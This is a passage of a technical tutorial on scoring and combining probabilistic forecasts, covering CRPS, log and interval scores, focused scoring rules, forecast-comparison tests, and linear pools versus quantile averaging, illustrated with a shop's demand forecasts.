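where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution. B's CRPS is 3.0 at an outcome of 125, 17.2 at 140 and 37.2 at 160. A point forecast of 120 would have scored 5, 20 and 40. When the outcome is far from the mean, the CRPS of a normal forecast is nearly the absolute error minus $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 2.8 units for B.

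At each threshold $x$, $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that demand will be at or below $x$, and the squared gap in the integral is the Brier score for that yes-or-no forecast. The CRPS is therefore the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds. If demand is 125, the Brier score at the threshold of 110 is 0.71 for A, who thought demand above 110 unlikely, and 0.0005 for B.

This also shows that the CRPS is proper. If the true CDF is $G$, the calculation for the Brier score applies at every threshold, and the expected CRPS is

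$$\int G(x)\big(1-G(x)\big)\,dx + \int\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2\,dx,$$

which is smallest when $F = G$.

The CRPS is also an integral over probability levels. The quantile loss, often called the pinball loss, for a forecast $q$ of the $\alpha$ quantile is

$$L_\alpha(q,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

Let $F^{-1}(\alpha)$ be the forecast's $\alpha$ quantile. Then

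$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_0^1 2L_\alpha\big(F^{-1}(\alpha),y\big)\,d\alpha.$$

A newsvendor who loses $2\alpha$ on each unit short and $2(1-\alpha)$ on each unit left over has a critical ratio of $\alpha$. If they trust the forecast, they order its $\alpha$-quantile, $F^{-1}(\alpha)$, and their cost is $2L_\alpha$, where $L_\alpha$ is the pinball loss. The CRPS is the average of this cost over all critical ratios from 0 to 1, weighted equally.

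The shop is one of these planners, with a critical ratio of 0.9. Under B's forecast it orders 126.4, and if demand is 125 it has 1.4 units left over, which gives a quantile loss of 0.14 at the 0.9 level. With the same forecast and demand, a planner with a ratio of 0.1 orders 113.6 and ends up 11.4 units short, for a loss of 1.14. The CRPS gives both planners equal weight, which is reasonable if many different people use the forecast or nobody knows the costs. A planner who knows their costs can use a score based on their own decision.

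Many forecasts are collections of simulated values, and for these another form is convenient:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average error of the simulated values, and the second gives credit for their spread.

Machine-learned weather models can train on this formula directly. A neural network produces several forecasts of the same weather, and the training procedure adjusts the network to lower the CRPS. Without the spread term, the network would do best by forecasting the median every time. In July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an ensemble trained on a version of the CRPS. It reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, including surface temperature. Google DeepMind's FGN model, also from 2025,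 trains on the CRPS of each variable at each location separately, but still produces realistic patterns across whole regions.

### How scores combine calibration and sharpness

Both scores can distinguish forecasters who look the same on a PIT histogram. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal and climatological forecasters were both calibrated. The formulas above give the ideal forecaster an expected log score of −1.42 and an expected CRPS of 0.56, compared with −1.77 and 0.80 for the climatological forecaster.

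Waghmare and Ziegel describe a general way to break down the average of any proper score, here with lower values better:

$$\text{average score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of the long-run distribution, which measures how hard the quantity is to predict. Miscalibration is the loss from stating probabilities that don't match what happens after such forecasts. Discrimination is the gain from telling one occasion apart from another. The climatological forecaster has neither miscalibration nor discrimination, so its CRPS equals the uncertainty, 0.80. The ideal forecaster's discrimination lowers its CRPS by 0.23. The shop could use this breakdown to tell whether a forecaster needs better information or only needs to widen or shift their distributions.

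### Why the two scores can disagree

Suppose demand is 160. B does better on the CRPS, scoring 37.2 to A's 54.4, because its distribution lies closer to 160. A does better on the log score, with −21.2 to B's −34.5, because it gave 160 a much higher density. Demand of 160 is six standard deviations from the mean of A and eight from the mean of B, using each forecast's own standard deviation.

One bizarre week is weak evidence, but the scores can also disagree on average. Suppose that demand really is normal with mean 120 and standard deviation 5, and that several forecasters know the mean but report different standard deviations. Their expected scores are:

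| Reported standard deviation | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | −3.84 | 3.05 |
| 5 (true) | −3.03 | 2.82 |
| 10 | −3.35 | 3.28 |

The true distribution has the best expected score under both rules because both are proper. The log score penalizes halving the standard deviation more than doubling it, because a narrow forecast assigns very low density to outcomes in its far tails. The CRPS penalizes doubling it more.

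Suppose that demand follows B's distribution for 49 weeks, then jumps to 160 in the fiftieth because a rival shop closes. A more cautious forecaster has the same mean as B but a standard deviation of 10. On the log score, B gains an average of 0.32 per week on the cautious forecaster in the 49 ordinary weeks, about 16 in total, but loses 23 in the fiftieth and falls behind. On the CRPS, B gains about 22 units in the ordinary weeks and loses only 3 in the last, so B stays well ahead. The cautious forecaster wins on the log score if such shocks come more often than about once in 74 weeks, but wins on the CRPS only if they come more often than about once in seven weeks.

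This asymmetry may also help explain why the best inflation factor in the pressure study was 2.41 under the log score but only 1.62 under the CRPS. The study used only five model runs, which will sometimes agree closely by chance, and a forecast that is much too narrow on such a day gets a very poor log score.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even after infinitely many outcomes. They argue that this is unavoidable and that people must choose a score to suit the application. If a single badly underestimated risk could ruin the user, the log score's sensitivity to the tails is useful. If the harm from errors is roughly proportional to their size, the CRPS reflects it better. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use both scores, with the CRPS as a more robust check because it depends less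 on the tails.

That robustness has its own drawback. If demand is 125, a point forecast of 123 gets a CRPS of 2, better than B's 3.0, even though it gave the actual outcome no probability and would have a log score of minus infinity.

The CRPS also depends on the scale of the quantity being forecast. Even for a perfect normal forecast, the expected CRPS is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so a product with ten times the standard deviation has ten times the expected CRPS. If the shop averages the CRPS over all its products, the volatile bestsellers will dominate the average. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version of the CRPS that Bolin and Wallin proposed in 2023 to correct for this. With the log score, changing the units of the forecast quantity adds the same constant to every forecaster's score, so the differences between their scores don't change.

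### Scoring quantiles and intervals

Many forecasters publish a handful of quantiles instead of a full distribution. Their users can still score them with the quantile loss, and for a central prediction interval they can use the interval score. If the interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0).$$

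The interval score is the width of the forecast interval plus a penalty for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 per unit.

Gneiting and Raftery demonstrated the interval score on a simulated series whose volatility changes from step to step. They compared three ways of making 95% intervals, with 100,000 intervals from each:

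| Method | Share of outcomes inside | Average width | Average interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles of the true distribution at each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Quantiles of the long-run distribution | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest intervals with 95% coverage on average | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

A planner who looked only at coverage and width would have picked the narrowest intervals. Those intervals are narrow because they shrink to a single point when volatility is highest, which is when the planner most needs a wide one. The true quantiles had the best interval score.

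The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals and the median, $m$. With $K$ central intervals at levels $1-\alpha_1,\dots,1-\alpha_K$, it is

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left[\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}(l_k,u_k;y)\right].$$

With these weights, the WIS equals twice the average quantile loss over all $2K+1$ quantiles. It approaches the CRPS as the forecaster adds more evenly spaced quantiles.

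Suppose B reports only a median of 120, a 50% interval from 116.6 to 123.4 and a 90% interval from 111.8 to 128.2. If demand is 125, the median contributes 2.5, the 50% interval 3.3 and the 90% interval 0.8. Dividing their sum by 2.5 gives a WIS of 2.7, compared with a CRPS of 3.0. About 1.0 of the WIS comes from the width of the intervals and 1.7 from forecasting too low. If the second part were often large, the shop could suspect that B's forecasts are biased.

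### Focusing on the outcomes that matter

A good average score can hide failures in the weeks that matter most. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a model whose accurate forecasts in the safe 95% of periods far outweigh, in the average, a catastrophic failure in the other 5%. A shop that worries about running out of stock might score forecasters mainly on how well they predict high demand.

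The obvious way to emphasize a region of interest, multiplying the log score by a weight that is large there, makes the score improper. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 when demand exceeds 125 and 0 otherwise, so the shop counts only the weeks with high demand. B believes there is a 16% chance that demand will exceed 125. If B reports that honestly, B's expected weighted score is −0.60 per week. If B instead claims that demand is certain to exceed 125, and keeps the same shape above that point, the density there becomes 6.3 times higher and the expected score rises to −0.31. The false claim does not lower B's score in the other 84% of weeks, because the shop ignores them. The same problem arises when people wait for an extreme event and then praise whoever predicted it.

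Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two fixes in 2011. The conditional likelihood score divides the density by the total probability the forecast gave to the region, then takes the logarithm. Exaggerating that probability no longer helps, since it cancels out, but the score now measures only the shape of the forecast within the region. A forecaster who puts the chance of demand above 125 at 80% would get the same score as B if their forecasts had the same shape above that point.

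The censored likelihood score fixes this. When the outcome is in the region, the score is the ordinary log density. When it is outside, the score is the log of the total probability that the forecast gave to everything outside. At 140, B's score is still −10.5. In any week with demand of 125 or less, it is $\log 0.84 = -0.17$. A forecaster who gives probability 1 to high demand scores minus infinity in the first week demand is 125 or less. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) builds the score by adding a log score for the density within the region to a score for whether the outcome crosses the threshold. Both parts are proper, so their sum is too.

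De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend the censored version to other scores. They treat everything outside the region of interest as a single outcome, in both the forecast and the observation, and then apply any strictly proper score. The resulting score is strictly proper for the part of the forecast inside that region.

A game illustrates why a score should sometimes distinguish only the outcomes that matter to the decision-maker. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball from a vase that holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls. He guesses that it holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's expected log score is better by 0.20, mainly because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim cares only about winning, and his guess gives the correct chance of that, while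 Pam's gives twice the correct chance. When orange and blue are merged into a single outcome, Jim's expected log score is better by 0.07.

A common approach for the CRPS is to weight the integral over thresholds instead of the score itself. The shop could add up the Brier scores only for thresholds above 125. This threshold-weighted CRPS is proper because each Brier score is proper and the weights don't depend on the outcome. When the region is everything above one threshold, it is the same as the censored CRPS that de Punder and colleagues propose. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) points out that when the region is an interval in the middle, such as a target range for inflation, the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability between the two sides. De Punder and colleagues offer a version without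 this dependence, although they accept that the extra information can be useful in some applications.

None of these scores can verify the extreme tail of a distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail and an arbitrarily close expected score. So a shop can use scores to judge whether a forecaster handles the busiest tenth of weeks well, but it can't rely on them to determine how likely a once-in-a-century week is.

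### Testing whether a difference is real

Two forecasters will almost never have the same average score, even if they are equally good. The usual test is the one that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two forecasters' scores in week $t$, and $\bar d$ its average over $n$ weeks. The test statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}},$$

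where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance of the differences. If they are correlated from week to week, as they often are when forecasts look several weeks ahead, $\hat\sigma^2$ must include twice the sum of the relevant autocovariances. If the expected scores are equal, DM is roughly standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that B's CRPS is better than a rival's by 0.5 units on average over a year. Suppose also that the weekly differences are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 3. The statistic is $0.5/(3/\sqrt{52}) = 1.2$, which is not significant. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the shop would need about 139 weeks of forecasts to reach 1.96. Differences of this size are quite hard to detect with weekly data and harder still with quarterly economic forecasts.

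The choice of score also affects the test. In the example with the rival shop's closure, the cautious forecaster leads in log score by an average of 0.15 per week, but the standard error is about 0.47 because the whole lead comes from a single week. The result is therefore weak evidence about which forecaster is better.

The test uses only the scores, so it works for any scoring rule and for forecasts from models, surveys or individual experts. In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White extended the approach to forecasting methods that re-estimate their models as new data arrive. Their framework can also test whether information available at the time could have predicted which method would do better next, which is useful if, for example, one forecaster is better in recessions and another in normal times.

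De Punder and colleagues ran tests of this kind in simulations and on financial, inflation and climate data. On the real data, they started with all the candidate models and removed those that scored significantly worse. Censored scores usually left fewer models than other focused scores did. They also prove that, when each of two competing hypotheses completely specifies the forecast density within the region of interest, the best possible test uses the total difference in censored log scores. In practice every model is somewhat wrong, so this result doesn't make the log score the best choice for every comparison.

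A fair test also has to score both forecasters on the same weeks. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different places or seasons reflect how predictable the outcomes were as well as the forecaster's ability. If A skipped the weeks around Christmas and B didn't, the shop should leave those weeks out of the comparison.

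## The linear pool: averaging probabilities

It can take years to establish that one forecaster is better than another, but the shop has to order stock every week, so in the meantime it can use both A and B. The simplest way to combine their distributions is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities they give to each event. A gives a 16% chance of demand above 110 and B gives 98%, so a pool with equal weights gives 57%.

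Let the component forecasts have CDFs $F_1,\dots,F_n$ and densities $f_1,\dots,f_n$, and let the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ be nonnegative and add up to 1. The pool's CDF and density are

$$F(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_iF_i(y),\qquad f(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_if_i(y).$$

You can draw a value from the pool by picking a forecaster at random, with probability equal to their weight, and then drawing from that forecaster's distribution. This suggests that the pool is exactly right when one forecaster has the correct distribution, nobody knows which one, and each forecaster's weight is the probability that theirs is correct. If each forecaster instead has only part of the relevant information, the pool is generally not the right distribution, which causes most of its problems.

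Another argument for the pool is that it is, on average, the distribution closest to the individual forecasts. At each value $y$, the weighted average of the $F_i(y)$ is the number with the smallest weighted average squared distance from them. The pool therefore minimises the weighted average of $\int (F-F_i)^2\,dy$. This integral is how much worse a forecaster's expected CRPS is when they report one distribution but believe the other. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves the same for a family of scores that includes the CRPS but not the log score.

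### The pool's mean and variance

Let forecaster $i$'s distribution have mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Since a draw from the pool comes from forecaster $i$ with probability $w_i$, the pool's mean is the weighted average of the component means:

$$\bar\mu=\sum_i w_i\mu_i.$$

The expected square of a draw from forecaster $i$ is $\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2$. Averaging these over forecasters and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the pool's variance:

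$$\sum_i w_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The average of the component variances reflects how unsure the forecasters are. The variance of the component means, which economists call disagreement, reflects how far apart their forecasts are. For A and B with equal weights, the average variance is $(100+25)/2=62.5$ and the disagreement is $10^2=100$. The pool's variance is the sum, 162.5, so its standard deviation is 12.7.

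| | A | B | Pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 12.7 |
| Central 90% interval | 83.6 to 116.4 | 111.8 to 128.2 | 87.2 to 126.5 |
| 0.9 quantile | 112.8 | 126.4 | 124.3 |
| Probability of demand above 130 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The pool is wider than either component. Its density has a low peak near 100, a peak about twice as high near 120, and a shallow dip around 108. The mean of 110 is close to the bottom of the dip.

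With a critical ratio of 0.9, the shop would order about 124 units. This is much closer to B's order than to A's because almost all of the pool's upper tail comes from B. The chance that demand exceeds 124.3 is less than 1% under A and nearly 20% under B.

The shop should calculate these numbers from the pool itself, not from its mean and standard deviation. A normal distribution with the same mean (110) and standard deviation (12.7) would give a 5.8% chance of demand above 130, almost five times the pool's figure.

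### Disagreement helps the mean and widens the distribution

The pool's mean is the point combination, since it is the weighted average of the component means. Unlike the 4.5 from Bates and Granger's formula, the pool's standard deviation also depends on how far apart this week's forecasts are. If B had forecast 101 instead of 120, the pool's standard deviation would be 7.9 instead of 12.7.

Disagreement has an exact effect on the accuracy of the mean. Take any outcome $y$. Expanding the squares around $\bar\mu$ gives

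$$\sum_i w_i(y-\mu_i)^2=(y-\bar\mu)^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance between each forecast and the averaged forecast. If A forecasts demand of 100 and B forecasts 120, the averaged forecast is 110 and the disagreement is 100. If demand turns out to be 115, A's squared error is 225 and B's is 25, which average 125. The averaged forecast has a squared error of 25, which is 100 less. The difference would be 100 for any other level of demand too.

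Krüger shows that the CRPS works the same way. The pool's CRPS is the weighted average of the component scores minus a term that measures how different the component distributions are, whatever the outcome. The pool therefore always scores better than that average when the forecasts differ, but not always better than the best forecaster. With two forecasters the term is $w_1w_2\int(F_1-F_2)^2\,dy$, which is 3.0 units for A and B. If demand is 110, the pool scores 3.7, better than A's 6.0 and B's 7.3. If demand is 125, it scores 8.2, better than A's 19.4 but much worse than B's 3.0.

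The pool has a different guarantee under the log score. With equal weights on two forecasters, the pool's density is at least half of the better forecaster's density at any outcome, so its log score is never more than $\log 2$, or 0.69, below the better one. If demand jumps to 160, A scores −21.2 and B scores −34.5. The pool scores −21.9, so it loses little compared with A and avoids the much larger loss from relying on B alone.

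All of this favours combining forecasters who differ. But disagreement also appears in the pool's variance, with a plus sign. It makes the mean more accurate while making the pool look less certain. Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, work out the size of the mismatch. Suppose each forecaster's stated variance equals their own average squared error. Write $\bar V$ for the expected average of the component variances and $\bar D$ for the expected disagreement. Then

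$$\text{expected pool variance}=\bar V+\bar D,\qquad \text{expected squared error of the pool's mean}=\bar V-\bar D.$$

The pool's variance is too large by $2\bar D$ on average. Suppose A and B are unbiased, with independent errors whose variances equal the stated ones. Their average variance is 62.5 and the expected disagreement is 31.25. The pool's variance then averages 93.75, but the mean's squared error averages 31.25, so the shop would plan for three times as much variance as it faces.

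Wu and Griffin note the irony that diversity is usually the reason for combining forecasts. Choosing the weights involves the same conflict. Knüppel and Krüger note that when all the forecasters are equally accurate, the weights that minimise the error of the mean also maximise expected disagreement, and therefore the excess variance. In one of their simulations, the best weight on the less accurate of two forecasters was 0.40 for the mean alone but 0.24 for a score that also took the variance into account. Wang and colleagues describe diversity as less well understood for probabilistic forecasts than for point forecasts.

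### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

The linear pool's excess width affects the calibration of its probabilities as well as its variance. In *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, Hora (2004) used Fourier analysis to prove that if two different density forecasts are both calibrated, no weighted average of them is calibrated unless it puts all the weight on one forecast. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) gave a much shorter proof of a stronger result, showing that the pool is always too wide, however many forecasts it combines.

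The variance of the probability integral transform (PIT) is one measure of dispersion. It is 1/12, or about 0.083, for a flat PIT histogram, smaller for a hump-shaped one, and larger for a U-shaped one.

Their Theorem 3.1 shows that any linear pool with positive weights is overdispersed, with a PIT variance below 1/12, if the component forecasts differ from one another and each has a PIT that has variance 1/12 and takes values over the whole range from 0 to 1. Calibrated forecasts meet the two PIT conditions.

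For the proof, let $Z_i=F_i(Y)$ be forecaster $i$'s PIT. The pool's PIT is

$$Z=F(Y)=\sum_i w_iF_i(Y)=\sum_i w_iZ_i,$$

the weighted average of the component PITs. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{var}(Z)=\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,\mathrm{cov}(Z_i,Z_j)\le\max_i\,\mathrm{var}(Z_i)=\tfrac1{12}.$$

The inequality holds because each PIT has variance 1/12, so the covariance of any two can't exceed 1/12, and the products $w_iw_j$ add up to 1. The two sides are equal only if every pair of PITs is perfectly correlated. Any two PITs would then differ by a constant, which must be zero because both range from 0 to 1. All the forecasters would therefore have the same PIT at every outcome, and their distributions could differ only at values that demand never takes. If they differ anywhere else, the variance of the pool's PIT is below 1/12.

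The loss of calibration can be large. If A and B are unbiased with independent normal errors of the size they state, their PITs are independent and the pool's PIT has variance 1/24. Demand then exceeds the pool's 0.9 quantile in only 2% of weeks. A shop that stocked to that quantile, expecting to run out in 10% of weeks, would pay for a lot of unsold stock.

The theorem doesn't contradict the case where the pool is exactly right. If either A or B has the correct distribution each week, but nobody knows which, neither is calibrated over the whole record because each is sometimes wrong.

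An average doesn't combine what the forecasters know, which is the deeper reason for the excess width and also why averaging point forecasts is inefficient. In one of Gneiting and Ranjan's examples, the probability of a yes-or-no event depends on two independent signals, and each forecaster sees one of them. If both signals have variance 1 and both forecasters correctly report 70% based on their own signals, any weighted average of their forecasts is 70%, but the probability given both signals is 93% because each forecaster has a separate reason to expect the event.

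Wallis illustrates the same loss for density forecasts with simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecaster uses only the latest value. The other gets data a period late and uses only the value before that. Each reports the correct distribution given the value it uses and gets a flat PIT histogram, but the histogram of their equally weighted pool has a hump. In one of the four settings, the forecasters' variances were 1.10 and 1.27, and the pool's averaged 1.34. A forecast using both past values would have had a variance of 1.

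### Why the pool still does well

The linear pool is still the most common way to combine density forecasts, even though it can be too wide. One reason is that its better mean can improve the forecast more than the extra width harms it.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested this on forecasts, made two days ahead, of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. They started with eight runs of a weather model, which took their starting conditions from different sources. They turned each run into a normal distribution with a correction for bias and a standard deviation of about 2°C, fitted the weights on 500 days, and tested the results on 559 later days. The individual forecasts were already somewhat too wide, with PIT variances between 0.067 and 0.074. The pool was worse, at 0.057. Yet its average log score was −2.01, while the components ranged from −2.17 to −2.04. The pool was the worst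 calibrated of the nine forecasts and still scored better than every component. (Pools that also correct the spread did better again.)

The other reason is that many component forecasts are too narrow, and the extra width from pooling corrects this. Gneiting and Ranjan offer this as an explanation for the pool's success. A single run of a weather model is an extreme case, since it is a point forecast with no spread. Knüppel and Krüger think forecasts based on human judgment are especially likely to be too narrow, because people tend to underestimate uncertainty, whereas fitted statistical models usually have roughly the right variance.

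How well pooling corrects overconfidence depends on how much the forecasters disagree. The pool's variance is right on average if the component variances fall short of the squared errors by $2\bar D$. If they fall short by more, the pool is still too narrow. Suppose two forecasters get equal weights and both have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The table compares the typical error of their averaged forecast with the pool's typical standard deviation when both state 10 and when both overconfidently state 7.

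| Correlation of errors | Actual error of the average | Pool, both state 10 | Pool, both state 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 7.3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the forecasters' overconfidence and the pool's extra width almost cancel. In general, an equally weighted pool of two equally accurate forecasters has the right variance if their stated variance equals their true error variance times the correlation of their errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the forecasters nearly always agree, so the pool adds little width and stays about as overconfident as they are.

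In the extreme case, two forecasters both forecast demand of 100 with a standard deviation of 5 every week, and both make the same errors, with a standard deviation of 10. The pool is then identical to each forecast, and demand falls outside its central 90% interval in 41% of weeks instead of 10%. Adding a third forecaster who copies the other two would not help. This case matters because, as Wang and colleagues observe, component forecasts usually come from overlapping data and similar methods, so their errors fall on opposite sides of the outcome less often than a combiner would like.

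Pooling can't repair components that are too wide either. The inequality in the proof above also holds for uncalibrated forecasts, so the pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed component. Krüger pooled ten forecasts of daily exchange rates, each based on a different length of past data. The pools were significantly too wide for the Canadian dollar and the pound, though not for the euro or the yen.

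Anyone pooling density forecasts should first check the components' PIT histograms and the correlation between their errors. If the histograms are U-shaped and the forecasters often differ, the plain pool is a sensible choice. If the histograms are flat, the pool is likely to be too wide, and an alternative such as averaging quantiles is worth considering.

### Is disagreement a good measure of uncertainty?

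The pool's variance goes up when forecasters disagree. This is reasonable if disagreement means the outcome is harder to predict, but that is an empirical claim, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt it.

In the example of A and B, whose errors are unbiased, independent and normal, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which give a combined forecast of 116 this week. With these weights, the combined error is uncorrelated with the gap between the two forecasts. If it were correlated, the shop could reduce the error by changing the weights, so these would not be the best ones. Because the error and the gap are jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes them independent. The combined forecast is therefore just as accurate in weeks when A and B are 20 units apart as in weeks when they agree.

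Knüppel and Krüger prove a version of this for any number of forecasters. If the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased, and the weights minimise the squared error of the mean, then disagreement is uncorrelated with that squared error, so the disagreement term makes the pool's variance noisier as well as too large.

These conditions are strict, and disagreement can be informative when they fail. With equal weights, the shop's combined forecast is 110, and a gap of 20 predicts that demand will be 6 units higher than that on average, because B is more accurate and gets too little weight. Disagreement can also rise along with the errors when the outcome becomes more volatile, though the forecasters' own variances may already reflect that.

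Knüppel and Krüger checked this on two sets of forecasts of US inflation from 1976 to 2018. One set came from a model that put a distribution with changing volatility around the average point forecast from a survey of professionals, and the other from a purely statistical model of inflation's trend and volatility. They compared the equally weighted linear pool with a version that has the same mean but leaves out the disagreement term.

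For forecasts of the current quarter, disagreement between the models seemed to help predict the size of the errors, especially with weights far from the best ones, but the scores of the pools with and without it didn't differ significantly. At the longest horizon, a year further ahead, the variance tracked the squared errors about equally well with and without disagreement. The pool without it scored significantly better there and, with one exception, at the horizons in between, but only by about 0.01 per quarter on the log score. Both models already overstated their uncertainty in this sample, so any added width was likely to hurt. If they had been overconfident, the comparison could have gone the other way.

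Krüger's more recent study of joint forecasts of two US inflation measures suggests that large disagreements can arise when one forecast uses outdated information. In forecasts for the current quarter, disagreement between a survey-based forecast and a statistical model made up 7% of the pool's total uncertainty on average, but 47% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. Both times the survey correctly forecast lower inflation than the model, because its respondents had already seen news from within the quarter that the model lacked. Those quarters were turbulent, so disagreement did rise when the economy became harder to predict. But much of the disagreement arose because the model lacked this news, and someone who knew that could have given the survey more weight instead of accepting a very wide pool.

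At the one-year horizon, where both inflation forecasts depend mostly on shocks that haven't happened yet, disagreement between them accounted for an average of only 3% of the pool's uncertainty. Its share was small even in 2008 and 2020. Forecasters who lack the same information about the future have little reason to disagree, so a planner who used disagreement as the only measure of uncertainty would underestimate it most at long horizons.

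The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes a linear pool of its survey respondents' distributions, and the European Central Bank does something similar. If the published distribution widens, respondents have either become less sure or moved further apart, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell which. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) separates the two effects in the European Central Bank's survey by computing each respondent's variance before averaging. The shop can do the same with A and B. Their average variance is 62.5 and their disagreement is 100, so most of this week's spread comes from the gap between them, and asking why they differ may help more than any choice of weights.

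## Averaging quantiles and correcting the pool's spread

The linear pool is too wide when its components are calibrated, and it gets wider as they move apart. A shop that wants a narrower combination can average values instead of probabilities. For the linear pool, it picks a level of demand, such as 110, and averages the probabilities that A and B give to demand at or below it. For the quantile average, it picks a probability, such as 0.9, and averages the two quantiles. A's 0.9 quantile is 112.8 and B's is 126.4, so the combined 0.9 quantile is 119.6. Repeating this at every probability $\alpha$ gives a full distribution, with the quantile function

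$$F^{-1}(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_iF_i^{-1}(\alpha).$$

Quantile averaging is also called Vincent averaging, after a 1912 paper. On a graph of the two CDFs, the linear pool averages the curves vertically, while quantile averaging does so horizontally.

### What quantile averaging does to the distribution

The $\alpha$ quantile of a normal distribution is $\mu+\sigma z_\alpha$, where $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile. The average of such expressions has the same form, so the quantile average of normal forecasts is also normal. Its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the forecasts' means and standard deviations. The same is true for any location-scale family, a set of distributions that differ only in centre and width.

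| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Two peaks | Normal |
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Central 90% interval | 87.2 to 126.5 | 97.7 to 122.3 |
| 0.9 quantile | 124.3 | 119.6 |
| Probability of demand above 130 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The quantile average always has the same mean as the pool and never has a larger variance. If we draw one probability $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and take every forecaster's quantile at $U$, each value is a draw from that forecaster's distribution, and their weighted average is a draw from the quantile average. Its mean is therefore the weighted average of the forecasters' means, which is also the pool's mean. The standard deviation of a weighted average is largest when its parts are perfectly correlated, so it can't exceed $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i$. The square of this bound is at most $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2$, which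 is the pool's variance without the disagreement term.

When the forecasts are normal, disagreement has no effect on the width of the quantile average. Its standard deviation would still be 7.5 if B had forecast 101 instead of 120.

Like the linear pool, the quantile average never has a worse CRPS than the average CRPS of its components. This is because the CRPS is an average of quantile losses, and each loss is a convex function of the quantile. Either method can have the lower CRPS in a given week. If demand is 110, the quantile average has a CRPS of 1.8 and the linear pool 3.7, but if demand is 125, the quantile average has 10.9 and the linear pool 8.2.

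### Which average is the right width?

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argued for averaging quantiles. They proved the results about the mean and variance, then compared the two averages on forecasts of US output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The second result is surprising because the quantile average is even narrower than the linear pool. They attribute this to the shape of the quantile average, which can make it the better forecast even then.

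Other comparisons disagree, including several reviewed in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023). Two studies of electricity prices favoured the linear pool and a third favoured quantile averaging, while a study of wave heights found little difference. Busetti found quantile averaging more accurate for quarterly growth and inflation.

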